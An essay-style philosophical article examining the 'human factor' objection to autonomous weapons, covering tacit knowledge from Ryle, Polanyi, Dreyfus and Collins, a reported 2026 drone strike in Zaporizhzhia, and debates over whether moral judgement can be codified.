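# Implicit Understanding and the "Human Factor" as an Objection to Autonomous Weapons

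## The objection and its background

The "human factor" objection to autonomous weapons is the argument that machines should not decide whom to kill, because they lack the gut feeling, empathy and common sense that let people avoid terrible mistakes. People who make the objection can accept that a machine aims better and reacts faster than a soldier. They argue that a good decision to kill draws on understanding that nobody has put into words, and that nobody can program a machine with understanding that can't be put into words. Some philosophers of war defend a stricter version, in which no set of rules can capture moral judgement. The philosopher Robin James described the objection in 2013 and took its name from an episode of a television crime drama.

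The drama was *Castle*, an American series about a novelist who works alongside a New York detective. The episode, "The Human Factor", is about a drone strike in Manhattan. In the scene that interested James, an official explains that a human drone operator once told a car full of newlyweds from a car full of suspected insurgents by trusting his gut, a difference the US military's protocols would have missed.

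It isn't clear what the operator noticed. It may have been flowers on the car, since according to a BuddyTV recap, one character stopped building drone programs when he imagined drones without human pilots, "unable to spot roses". If so, a programmer could easily write a rule that flowers on a car often mean a wedding. It would be hard to list in advance every such cue that might matter, which the operator didn't need to do.

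The scene is also fictional and depicts a success. It is good evidence of how people imagine the human factor, but not that real operators have it. The murder in the same episode weakens the case for the human factor, because a human decided on that strike and was driven by feeling. The killer is a son, angry at his father for abandoning the family, who gets hold of a program for overriding military drones.

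### James's account of the reasoning

In *Stop And Drone* (2013), a guest post on the sociology site The Society Pages, James explained the thinking behind the scene. James argued, roughly, that empathy, gut feeling and common sense give people access to information in emotional, aesthetic and social norms. Computer code consists of propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false and that people can therefore write down and pass on. The knowledge that saves the newlyweds does not come in that form, so on this view even the best AI cannot process it.

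James calls this knowledge "implicit understanding", a term the post credits to philosophers. It means what a person knows or grasps without having put it into words. The post gives the examples of someone who understands a song as music but can't name its key or chord changes, and of walking, which most people can do but couldn't teach through a set of written or spoken steps. People acquire this understanding from the culture they grow up in, repeated practice and peer pressure.

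James calls code "a type of logical proposition", but a line in a program is usually an instruction, which is neither true nor false. A better version would be that programmers can only write instructions that rest on something they can state. "Do not fire on wedding cars" is useless to a machine until somebody says what marks out a wedding car. This version preserves the main point, but it also shows how much the argument depends on the assumption that a person writes the rules by hand.

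James's post gives the clearest short statement of this objection, but only to argue against it, on the basis that people's common sense carries the prejudices of their society. This argument addresses only the claim about people. James gives no opinion on whether AI will ever know things implicitly and calls the question irrelevant, because in James's view the problem lies with the humans.

### Drones, autonomous weapons and the loop

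The operator in *Castle* was flying a drone, but the objection is about autonomous weapons. A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. If it is remotely piloted, a crew elsewhere watches through its cameras and decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN guidance uses nearly the same definition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), which reports on the November 2026 talks where states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

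A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if software keeps it level. A missile that flies to coordinates somebody typed in is not autonomous in this sense either, because a person picked the target. An autonomous weapon need not be a drone, and could be a gun on a ship.

Writers on autonomous weapons often describe the human's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, the machine may find and propose targets, but it cannot fire until a person approves the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine selects targets and fires unsupervised. A weapon counts as autonomous if the human is on the loop or out of it, since in both cases the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.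 A supervisor on the loop can stop an attack only with a working link to the weapon and enough time to use it.

If the investigators are right, a Russian drone strike in Ukraine on 6 July 2026 is a good example of a human out of the loop. A group of Molniya drones, small winged aircraft, attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and one killed three civilians: a student of 19 and two men of 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that nobody was flying it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of a *New York Times* investigation, describes their evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six were flying together, and none was emitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, inside the wrecks. The one from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain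 images the drone used to steer.

The investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. Near it, the drone picks its own final target, perhaps a propane tank, which it has been trained to recognise. Both armies had already used machine vision on a large scale, but only in the last stretch of an attack, to lock on to a target an operator had chosen. Ukraine is also running tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

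The evidence comes from one side in the war, and it has gaps. Reporters photographed the computers in two wrecks, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article. That drone may also have missed the target it had selected. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news report on the same investigation, it was trying to reach the petrol station when it crashed into a wall. Still, nobody can call back a drone that has no antenna, regardless of how its software is interpreted.

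According to the investigators, a person had already decided to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. The machine chose what to hit once it got there. A person watching the camera might have seen people at the pumps and turned the drone away, as someone who believes in the human factor will say. But it matters which decision the objection is about, because "the decision to kill" can hide a series of choices that different people and machines make at different times.

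### The argument in four premises

Step by step, the objection looks like this:

- Premise 1: People cannot put implicit understanding into words or code.
- Premise 2: A machine can act only on what people have put into code.
- Premise 3: Good decisions to kill need implicit understanding.
- Premise 4: Humans have sound implicit understanding and use it when they decide.
- Conclusion: Humans, and not autonomous weapons, should make decisions to kill.

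From premises 1 and 2 it follows that a machine cannot act on implicit understanding. Add premise 3 and it follows that a machine cannot make good decisions to kill. That is as far as the claims about machines go, and it isn't far enough, because machines could decide badly and people could decide worse. Premise 4 is there to rule this out. (There is also an unstated premise, that decisions to kill should go to whoever makes them better. Most people on either side would accept it, though a pacifist might reply that nobody should be making them.)

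Premise 4 claims both that operators use their common sense and that their common sense is good. An operator with excellent common sense could still fail to use it, because the decision takes four seconds or because the operator accepts whatever the screen recommends. James challenges the second claim by arguing that operators' common sense may be poor.

Premise 3 covers every decision to kill. If only some of these decisions need implicit understanding, the argument supports only the conclusion that humans should make those ones. "Need" also has to mean that there is no other way to get the decision right. A pocket calculator gets sums right without a bookkeeper's feel for figures. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that a machine could not reach equally good decisions by a method no soldier uses. The fact that good soldiers rely on instinct is not enough to show this.

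Two other well-known objections are that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing by a machine, and that letting a machine choose who dies violates the victim's dignity even when it chooses correctly. Neither depends on what machines can know, so both could succeed even if the human factor argument failed, and both would apply even to a machine with flawless judgement.

### Two meanings of "code"

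The word "code" appears in both premises 1 and 2, but its most natural reading is different in each. The step from these premises to the claim that machines cannot act on implicit understanding may therefore fail, even though it looks simple.

In premise 1, "code" suggests rules and statements that a person writes, which James groups with words and logic. In this sense the premise is plausible, for the same reason that few people could write a manual for walking. In premise 2, "code" suggests everything in a machine's memory that governs what it does. This makes the premise close to a truism, since a computer can act only on what is in its memory. But a modern machine's memory contains a good deal that no person wrote. In machine learning, engineers use examples to set a program's internal numbers, without writing the rule it will follow. Meduza's account of the Zaporizhzhia drone uses "code"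 in this wider sense when it reports that experts examined the drone's "code" and learned from it which targets training had prepared the drone to recognise.

An argument is invalid if its premises could all be true and its conclusion false, so one imaginary case is enough to show that this one is invalid. Suppose engineers collect many pictures of cars, some of them on the way to weddings, and adjust a program's numbers until it sorts new pictures as reliably as the operator in *Castle* would. Nobody has said what a wedding car looks like, and perhaps nobody could, so premise 1 is true of written rules. The program runs only on the contents of its memory, so premise 2 is true of code in the wide sense. Yet the machine draws the distinction that the argument concludes it can't draw. Whether anyone could build this program, and whether it would work in a country whose weddings were missing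 from the pictures, are factual questions that don't affect whether the argument is valid.

To be valid, the argument has to use "code" in the same sense in both premises, and each way of doing that has a price:

| "Code" in premise 1 | "Code" in premise 2 | What happens to the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | Written rules | Valid, but premise 2 is false of any machine that runs on numbers set by training |
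| Everything in memory | Everything in memory | Valid, but premise 1 now means that no set of numbers, however engineers arrive at it, could do the work of implicit understanding |
| Written rules | Everything in memory | Both premises are plausible, and the argument is invalid |

(Strictly speaking, the remaining combination is valid too: if implicit understanding cannot be anywhere in a machine's memory, it cannot be in the written rules either. But that version takes on the harder reading of both premises, so nobody has a reason to prefer it.)

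In 2013 the difference was easy to miss because the alternative to the operator in the *Castle* scene was a protocol, a set of written rules, and the narrow reading works against a protocol. If the machine has learned from examples, a defender of the objection can argue that such machines still cannot learn the particular things that decisions to kill require, which makes the dispute largely one about evidence. The defender can instead argue that implicit understanding depends on something no stored numbers could supply, such as having a body or being able to feel, but must then explain why a good decision needs that.

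The Zaporizhzhia drone does not help much in choosing between the two. If the investigators are right, it shows that a cheap computer can pick out a target nobody pointed it to. But propane tanks look much the same everywhere, so recognizing one is weak evidence that a machine could recognize a wedding, which looks different from place to place.

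## What implicit understanding is and how much of it can be stated

James probably took the term "implicit understanding" from the philosopher Alexis Shotwell, whose book about race, gender and unspoken knowledge, *Knowing Otherwise*, James had discussed in a 2011 blog post. Shotwell (2011) used the term for people's understanding of "things that cannot be or are not spoken". This broad definition includes things as easy to state as the rule about flowers on wedding cars, but Premise 1 requires understanding that is much harder to state.

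Someone who claims that a piece of understanding can't go into words could mean any of three things:

- Nobody has stated it yet, although somebody could.
- The person who has it can't state it, although somebody else could.
- Nobody could state it.

Premise 1 works only if nobody could state the implicit understanding, because the objection is about what engineers can build into a weapon, and engineers can use anyone's description. If a drone operator has never said how to recognise a wedding party, an engineer can ask. If the operator tries to explain and can't, the engineer can look through recordings of the convoys the operator spared for what they had in common. Written rules are hopeless only if no observer, however patient, could say what the operator was responding to.

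The philosophers whose work gives premise 1 most of its appeal mostly argued for something weaker.

### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing *how* to do something, such as swim. Ryle's opponents, whom he called intellectualists, held that people act intelligently by first considering the right propositions and then acting on them. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that if this were so, nobody could ever do anything intelligently:

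1. Suppose that acting well always requires first consulting a rule.
2. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A person may pick a rule that doesn't fit the situation, or pick the right one and misapply it.
3. So, by step 1, consulting the rule well requires first consulting another rule, about which rule to use and how.
4. Consulting that rule well requires consulting yet another, and so on without end.
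5. Nobody can finish an endless series of consultations before acting, yet people do act well. So step 1 is false.

Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim there is. The opponent memorises them and can recite them, but still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or what following it would involve. Adding maxims about when to use the others would leave him with the same difficulty.

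Ryle borrowed another example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher offers an extra premise, that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it and still can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could go on adding premises forever without helping, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw an inference, and accepting another truth doesn't supply that ability.

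This is a strong argument that skill doesn't consist in consulting rules. Hertzberg (2023) points out in *Acting Automatically* that even a person following assembly instructions has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one, so at least some skills have to work without instructions. The argument leaves open whether anyone could write down what a skilled person does, and Ryle thought someone could. He wrote that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice, to explain" why a skilled person tends to succeed. His examples were Izaak Walton on fishing, Mrs Beeton on cooking and Aristotle on reasoning, who all drew principles from the practice of people who already had the skill. He also wrote that experts in a discipline "cannot tell us what they know". These remarks are compatible if an observer can state principles that the expert can't.

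Computers also escape the regress, which is a difficulty for the objection to autonomous weapons. A computer's circuits carry out an instruction without looking up a rule for doing so. The teacher couldn't make the pupil infer anything by adding premises, but a programmer can build in an operation that draws conclusions from premises, and programmers have done so since the 1950s. Ryle's chess player also turned out to be a poor guide to what machines can do with written rules. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of possible moves and scored the results by criteria that its engineers had largely written by hand. It didn't need a clever player's feel for which maxim fits. However, chess has a fixed board and a short list of legal moves, which a road in a war zone lacks.

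### The reply that knowing how is knowing that

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the intellectualist view in the article *Knowing How*. They argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case, and that Ryle's regress does not arise.

The regress arises only if people must perform a separate, skilled act of considering a truth every time they use it. Stanley and Williamson denied that people must do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a driver who brakes at a red light, using the knowledge that the light is red without first having to deliberately contemplate the proposition "there is a red light ahead". If people can use what they know automatically, there is no separate act that requires a further rule.

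Ryle's defenders have answered that people can do even automatic things, such as remembering to check a blind spot, intelligently or stupidly, so the question of what makes them intelligent remains. Stanley replied that Ryle would face the same question, because if people need to know how to use their knowledge of facts, they presumably also need to know how to use their know-how. The intellectualists seem to have the stronger argument here, at least against the version of the regress in which people must consult a rule before acting. On some readings, though, Ryle only wanted to show that people can act on their knowledge without contemplating it first, which Stanley and Williamson would accept.

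Their positive case starts from grammar. "Mary knows how to swim" looks like "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing a truth that answers the question "where?". So, they argued, Mary knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. Critics have replied that this argument depends heavily on English. French and Italian speakers can say that somebody "knows to swim", and Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something.

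Another, more obvious problem is that Mary could know the relevant truth and still be unable to swim. Suppose an instructor points at somebody doing the crawl and tells her, truly, that this is a way in which she could swim. Mary believes this and now knows it, but if somebody pushes her into the pool she will still sink. Stanley and Williamson replied that Mary has to grasp the truth in a practical way, under a "practical mode of presentation", and that watching somebody else doesn't give her this. Many philosophers found the idea obscure, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that it doesn't solve the problem. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, went further and denied that Stanley and Williamson had given any reason to take it seriously. Carlotta Pavese has defended it by comparing practical ways of thinking to computer programs. A program breaks a task down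 into operations that the system can already perform, so a system that represents the task in that form can do it.

Premise 1 doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate, even though James's account of the objection relies heavily on the idea that some knowledge doesn't consist of propositions. Stanley and Williamson disagree with Ryle about what sort of thing a skill is, while premise 1 is about what somebody could write down. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the swimmer knows a truth, but that truth may be "*this* is a way to swim", grasped in a practical way that a listener doesn't pick up from the words. The sentence is no use to a programmer, so knowledge how could be propositional in their sense while premise 1 is true. If Ryle is right, the swimmer's skill isn't knowledge of any truth, but a physiologist might still be able to describe the strokes well enough for an engineer to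 build a swimming machine. In that case premise 1 is false of swimming.

### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He called what people know but can't fully tell tacit knowledge. This is a narrower idea than implicit understanding, since an unspoken assumption can be false and so not be knowledge. Polanyi's phrase is less clear than it looks because, as the blog post *Tacit knowledge* (2020) points out, it defines the tacit only as what people can't tell, and that depends on what counts as telling.

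Polanyi's most famous example is riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that cyclists may have no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. But he had already explained how they do it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the slower the bicycle is going, the sharper the turn has to be.

The physics is short. Suppose a bicycle leans at an angle θ from the vertical while travelling at speed v around a curve of radius r. Gravity tips it further over. The turn pushes it back upright, for the same reason that standing passengers lurch outwards when a bus goes round a corner. The two effects balance when tan θ = v²/(gr), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s². Rearranging gives:

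r = v²/(g tan θ)

At a lean of 10° and a speed of 5 m/s, which is an ordinary 18 km/h, r is 25/(9.81 × 0.176), or about 14.5 metres. At 2.5 m/s it is only 3.6 metres. Halving the speed divides the radius by four, which is why people wrench the handlebars about when they ride very slowly. To come upright again, the cyclist has to turn a little more tightly than the formula says, and on any wider curve the bicycle keeps falling. (The formula assumes a steady turn and ignores the thickness of the tyres and the spin of the wheels, so a real controller would need corrections.)

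This rule would be useless to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody can estimate an angle and a speed, square the speed and divide in time to avoid falling, and a child who could would still have to learn how it feels to turn the handlebars by the right amount. A machine can measure the lean with one sensor and the speed with another, and use a motor to turn the handlebars many times a second. Robots can in fact ride bicycles. Héder argues in *Knowing your robot* that autonomous robots have tacit knowledge, at least at the level of animals, partly because they do such things with little or no ability to explain them.

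So "you can't put it into words" may mean that no words would teach a person to do it, or that no words would be enough for an engineer to build a machine that does it. Words clearly can't teach cycling, but cycling is a counterexample to Premise 1, which is about what an engineer could use.

Héder gives another example in the same spirit. Swimmers float better because they keep some extra air in their lungs, and most of them do this without noticing. Polanyi's point is that swimmers rely on something they can't tell anyone about. But Polanyi has just told us about it. Anyone who describes a piece of tacit knowledge in this much detail has shown that somebody can state it, even if the swimmer can't. This makes it hard to support premise 1 with examples. (It doesn't refute premise 1 either. If some knowledge is beyond anybody's power to state, it will naturally be missing from philosophers'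 lists of well-described cases.)

Polanyi's story about learning to read X-rays is better evidence. In the radiology class he attended as a medical student, the professor tried to explain what to look for in pictures of lungs but could only speak vaguely. The students who specialised learned by having things pointed out to them, and proved themselves on new images for which the right answer was already known. The professor was an expert with every reason to state this knowledge but couldn't, and apparently no textbook could either. This is still only evidence that nobody *had* stated it. The story also shows that people can pass on what they can't state through examples. Whether machines can learn that way too is a separate question from premise 1.

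### Dreyfus on rules and their exceptions

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that knowledge nobody could state was common, and he based a long campaign against artificial intelligence on this. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he accused AI researchers of assuming that anything people do skilfully can be turned into exact rules. He pointed out that this confuses the claim that rules can describe the behaviour with the claim that something could produce the behaviour by following those rules. Physicists can describe a planet's orbit with equations, but the planet isn't solving them, and cyclists aren't working out v²/(g tan θ) either, consciously or unconsciously.

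This is convincing about cyclists, but it gives little support to premise 1, since a machine may follow rules that people don't. Dreyfus's more serious argument was about everyday situations, where rules hold only if other things are equal. For example, flowers on a car mean a wedding, unless there is a funeral or a festival that week, or insurgents have noticed that wedding cars get through. A programmer can write a rule for each exception, but those rules have exceptions too. People seem to cope because they already understand the situation and what matters in it, and Dreyfus denied that this understanding was a further set of rules.

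Ryle's regress comes up again here, and this time it is a real problem for programmers. A computer needs no further rule to carry out an instruction, but somebody has to specify when that instruction is the right one, and in an open-ended world the specification may never be finished.

*Mind over Machine* (1986), which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, describes a study of US Air Force instructor pilots, who taught their students a fixed order for scanning the cockpit instruments. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes, the instructors didn't follow the order they taught and, as far as the psychologists could tell, weren't following any rule. The finding suggests that a skill can't be reliably programmed from interviews with the people who have it. But the instructors may have followed a pattern that the psychologists didn't find with the eye-tracking equipment of the 1970s.

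Dreyfus was right that handwritten rules soon fail to cover everyday situations. The claim that nobody could ever write enough of them is harder to defend. The regress of rules for applying rules has to stop somewhere in people too, presumably in the brain, which determines what is relevant without looking up a rule. Someone may one day be able to describe how it does this. Héder is impatient with this style of argument, in which the critic picks something that people have and computers lack and declares it necessary for real intelligence.

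### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge according to why people haven't stated it.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because of their relationships with each other. They may be keeping it secret, assume that everyone already knows it, or not realise that it matters. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. They needed contact with somebody who had built one.

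*Somatic* tacit knowledge is hard to state or use because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Collins classed balancing on a bicycle as somatic. If people thought much faster, or if gravity were so weak that bicycles fell over very slowly, a beginner could ride by following the formula for balancing. On this view, the knowledge is not special, and people are just too slow to use the formula.

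*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people get it by living in that society. Collins's example was riding the same bicycle in traffic. The cyclist has to know when a driver is likely to give way, what it means if the driver looks up, and how much rudeness is normal. These conventions vary from city to city and change over the years. Collins thought collective knowledge was the kind that nobody knows how to make explicit, or how to build into a machine that takes no part in social life.

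For premise 1, this division is the most useful one in the literature. An engineer can get at relational knowledge by asking more questions, and can make use of somatic knowledge by building a faster machine. That leaves collective knowledge, which includes what the operator in *Castle* needed, because what a wedding looks like depends on local custom. The wedding is therefore a much better example for the objection than cycling. Still, Collins gives more reason to think that a list of customs would be incomplete and soon out of date than that any particular custom is impossible to state, and sociologists and travel writers regularly state them.

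### Shotwell's four kinds

Shotwell's categories are broader because she wanted to understand how people change politically rather than how to build something. She distinguished skill, bodily knowing, common sense that people could put into words but haven't, and feeling. She insisted that these always come mixed together and was suspicious of any sharp line between what people can and can't say. Her account is therefore unlikely to support premise 1, which depends on such a line.

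Shotwell's example of this mixture is repairing a warped bicycle wheel. Mechanics and books taught her part of the skill in words, such as to think of the spoke as a screw. Past a fairly low level of skill, the words were only approximate, and she had to learn the rest by working on wheels. She also noticed that many women who came to the workshop where she volunteered had grown up with the assumption that wrenches weren't for them, and had to get used to handling tools with confidence before they could learn the skill. The work also involved common sense about whether a broken wheel was worth fixing, as well as frustration and then pleasure.

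*Skill* doesn't generally meet the standard that premise 1 sets. The mechanic can't fully explain how to straighten a wheel, but bicycle factories have machines that measure the wobble in a rim and tighten the spokes to remove it. There may be skills that nobody could describe well enough for an engineer to work from, but somebody has to show this case by case, and a skilled person's inability to describe a skill doesn't show that nobody could.

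*Bodily knowing* includes having an image of one's own body, feeling like a girl or a boy, and shaking hands in a way that comes across as friendly or aggressive. An observer can describe an aggressive handshake, but no description can give someone the feeling of having a certain body. That feeling is a good candidate for something nobody can put into words, at least not words that would replace the experience. Anyone who uses it to object to autonomous weapons would have to show that a good decision to kill depends on having the experience, and that information about how people stand and move isn't enough.

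*Feeling* is similar. Bradley's review of *Knowing Otherwise* called this category "rather unclear", which is somewhat fair, since Shotwell says both that feeling can be a kind of understanding and that people don't generally count it as knowledge. Her remark about things that feel "fishy" suggests a way to clarify it. When a convoy feels wrong to an operator, the feeling is a way of knowing about the convoy only if something about the convoy set it off. Somebody might then be able to say what that was, even though no words could convey the feeling.

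*Common sense*, on Shotwell's definition, is what people could put into words and haven't. Taken literally, this means it fails the standard straight away. The philosopher Garry (2013), in *Anti-Racist Solidarity Work*, sorted the four kinds on exactly this basis, and concluded that nobody can ever fully capture skill, bodily knowing and emotional knowledge in propositions, while common sense is merely not propositional yet. (She would add knowing another person, in the way that one might know Michelle Obama, as a further kind that propositions can't capture. A drone operator watching strangers from another continent doesn't have that.)

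This is nearly the reverse of what Collins's division suggests, which is that skills like cycling are tractable and social knowledge is the problem. But the two answer different questions. Garry asks whether the knowledge *consists* of propositions, and a cyclist's ability to balance clearly doesn't. Collins asks what stops people from making it explicit, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. They are also not so far apart on common sense, since Garry thinks that looking closely at our assumptions can uncover some of the propositions in them, "even if not all".

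James's own criticism of Shotwell, in *Artistic Know-How, Aesthetics, and (Anti-)Humanism*, makes premise 1 look weaker still. James, who trained in music education before philosophy, objected that much of what Shotwell calls implicit is only "implicit to philosophy". An oboist knows whether a note is in tune and adjusts the lips accordingly, and is fully aware of this knowledge without holding it in words. (An electronic tuner can measure the pitch too, although a good player will depart from the tuner to match the rest of the orchestra.) James argued that power makes knowledge implicit, meaning that a society's dominant habits of thought determine which kinds of knowledge people find easy to express. If so, much implicit understanding is unstated because the people whose words count never learned it, not because it can't be put into words. James also noted that expressing something in language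 doesn't require speech, and listed the programming languages C++ and BASIC among the alternatives.

Jacobson's review of *Knowing Otherwise* gives a more general reason to be cautious about what people report of their own minds. Jacobson complained that the book makes many claims about mental causes and effects without experimental support, and pointed to psychological research which suggests that introspection is a poor guide to how our minds work. An operator who says "I just knew" is probably sincere, but isn't in a good position to tell whether the knowledge was beyond words or came from a cue that could be described, such as a bunch of flowers on the bonnet.

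The best case for premise 1 is therefore common sense as a whole. People could state almost any single item of it but could never finish the list, because the items are endless, have exceptions, and change. "Nobody could state it" then means that nobody could state all of it in advance. A programmer who has written a thousand rules about weddings can always add another after seeing a wedding convoy that fits none of them, but the operator has to recognise that convoy the first time.

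## Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

The list of rules that a programmer could never finish was for recognising a wedding, since nobody needs a rule to know that bombing one is wrong. Moral judgement is a further difficulty, because two officers could agree on every fact about a proposed attack, including who is in the building and how many of them will die, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. If no rules could settle that disagreement, a machine that recognised every wedding would still lack something needed to decide whether to attack.

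The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a finite set of rules could capture it and a machine could apply those rules without any further judgement.
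2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Step 2 is premise 1 of the human factor objection, restricted to morality. Step 1 plays the same role in the argument as premise 2 and has the same weakness if "code" means only what people write by hand. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that better engineering could never answer, unlike the complaint that targeting software is unreliable, which may stop being true.

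They left open what moral judgement requires, if not rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together. They thought, partly because of Dreyfus's arguments about rules, that a programmed machine would lack all three.

### McDowell and Dancy

For step 2 they drew on John McDowell's article *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell agreed with Aristotle that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtly someone drew up a moral code, he wrote, there would always be situations where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". A rule against lying usually works well, but it fails when a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. Someone can add an exception for murderers, but McDowell claimed that the amended code would fail in some other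 case.

McDowell rejected the idea that people who judge consistently must be following some rule, even one they can't state. He used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that this continues in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. So even in arithmetic, consistency depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, which no stated rule can supply.

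This is a good argument that judgement can be consistent without a code behind it, but it is a poor objection to machines, since a pocket calculator can keep adding 2 without the pupil's difficulty. That leaves McDowell's claim that every moral code fails somewhere, which he thought an unprejudiced reader would simply see. Many readers agree, but when a rule's verdict strikes somebody as wrong, either the rule or the person could be mistaken.

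Jonathan Dancy, who defended moral particularism, argued that codes fail because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against an act in another, so no general principle can determine how that feature counts.

If a town's residents would enjoy watching a firework display, that is a reason to tell them when it starts. Now suppose an army is about to bomb the headquarters of an enemy commander whom the residents hate, and could announce the time so that they can watch from their roofs. Their enjoyment no longer seems to be a reason for the announcement, and most people would say it makes the announcement worse.

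The crowd's enjoyment has become a reason against the announcement, rather than remaining a reason for it that the ugliness of the spectacle outweighs. If the crowd enjoyed the spectacle twice as much, the announcement would seem more repellent, whereas it would be slightly better if enjoyment were still a small point in its favour. A program that gave enjoyment a fixed positive weight would therefore misjudge this case, and its error would grow with the crowd's enjoyment.

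### The generalists' reply

Moral generalists, who think that morality consists of principles or at least depends on them, can accept this example. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge pointed out that a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts for or against an act. They gave the principle that pleasure counts in favour of an act only if the pleasure isn't sadistic. Similarly, before the war starts, a programmer could write a rule that a crowd's enjoyment counts in favour of an event unless the crowd is enjoying somebody's suffering, in which case it counts against the event. That rule gives the right answer about both the fireworks and the bombing.

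A particularist will look for an exception to the exception. Perhaps the enemy commander tortured half the town, and his victims' relief at his death isn't a further evil. The generalist adds another clause to cover this case, and the two sides then disagree about whether the list of clauses ever ends.

McKeever and Ridge argued, roughly, that moral judgement must be expressible as rules. Wise people have finite minds but judge well in situations they have never faced, which would be mysterious if there were no limit to the considerations that might matter. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a related argument about learning. Children hear adults call a limited number of things wrong, then apply the word to new cases in ways other people mostly understand and accept. It's hard to see how anyone could do this if wrong acts had no pattern in common.

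These arguments seem right. They make it likely that good moral judgement follows a pattern, and so that Dancy's conclusion is too strong. But the pattern could be too long to write down, or people might only be able to express it in words like "cruel", which themselves take judgement to apply. McKeever and Ridge defended principles as a goal for moral thinkers, and nobody has a finished list that an engineer could use.

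### Principles that take judgement to apply

Purves and colleagues don't need Dancy to be right, because much of their support comes from philosophers who believe in moral principles but don't think anyone can apply them mechanically. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that require no exceptions. W. D. Ross listed a few basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, but thought that when two conflict, a person can only study the situation until one seems more pressing. Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, says that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation.

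A principle can be true without exception and still be no use to a programmer. One example is "Do not cause more harm than the aim justifies", which is much like a rule in the law of war. An officer who accepts this principle completely still has to decide how much harm is too much.

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons read Aristotle as offering a good rule for every situation: do what the wise person would do. But only a wise person can follow it. They are willing to suppose that an AI could be as good as a nice teenager, who means well and copes with routine cases, but they deny that it could tell when to break a rule and what to do instead. They think the same limit applies to machines that learn from examples.

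A generalist can therefore refute Dancy without refuting Purves and colleagues, because codifiability in their sense requires true principles that leave nothing to judgement. Step 2 is quite plausible on that definition.

Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, replies that moral judgement is hard to codify because people are inconsistent with themselves and with one another. If so, critics who hold this against machines are asking more of them than of soldiers. This is partly right, since no code could match everyone's verdicts if the verdicts conflict. But inconsistency doesn't explain why a thoughtful and fairly consistent person still can't write down how she decides. Arandjelović also argues that interpreting a principle must be a mechanical process, because the brain obeys the laws of physics. That shows that a physical system can interpret principles, but not that it does so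 by rules anybody could state.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh is more optimistic about writing the rules. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), he suggests that people have already codified much of their moral competence, and that the whole body of North American law is a good first approximation to it. Where the law doesn't cover a case, a machine might copy people's moral reflexes without anyone having to state them as rules. He adds that no single machine would have to master all of morality, because no person does. A judge doesn't gather evidence and a corporal doesn't declare war, so a machine would only have to do one job as well as the fallible person who does it now.

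MacIntosh also thinks people overestimate how exact moral judgement is. He imagines a machine that sentences criminals. A human interviewer rates each offender's remorse from one to ten, and the machine gives lighter sentences for higher scores. This sounds crude, but he suspects we might come to find it acceptable, because law and morality leave a good deal of latitude about the right sentence.

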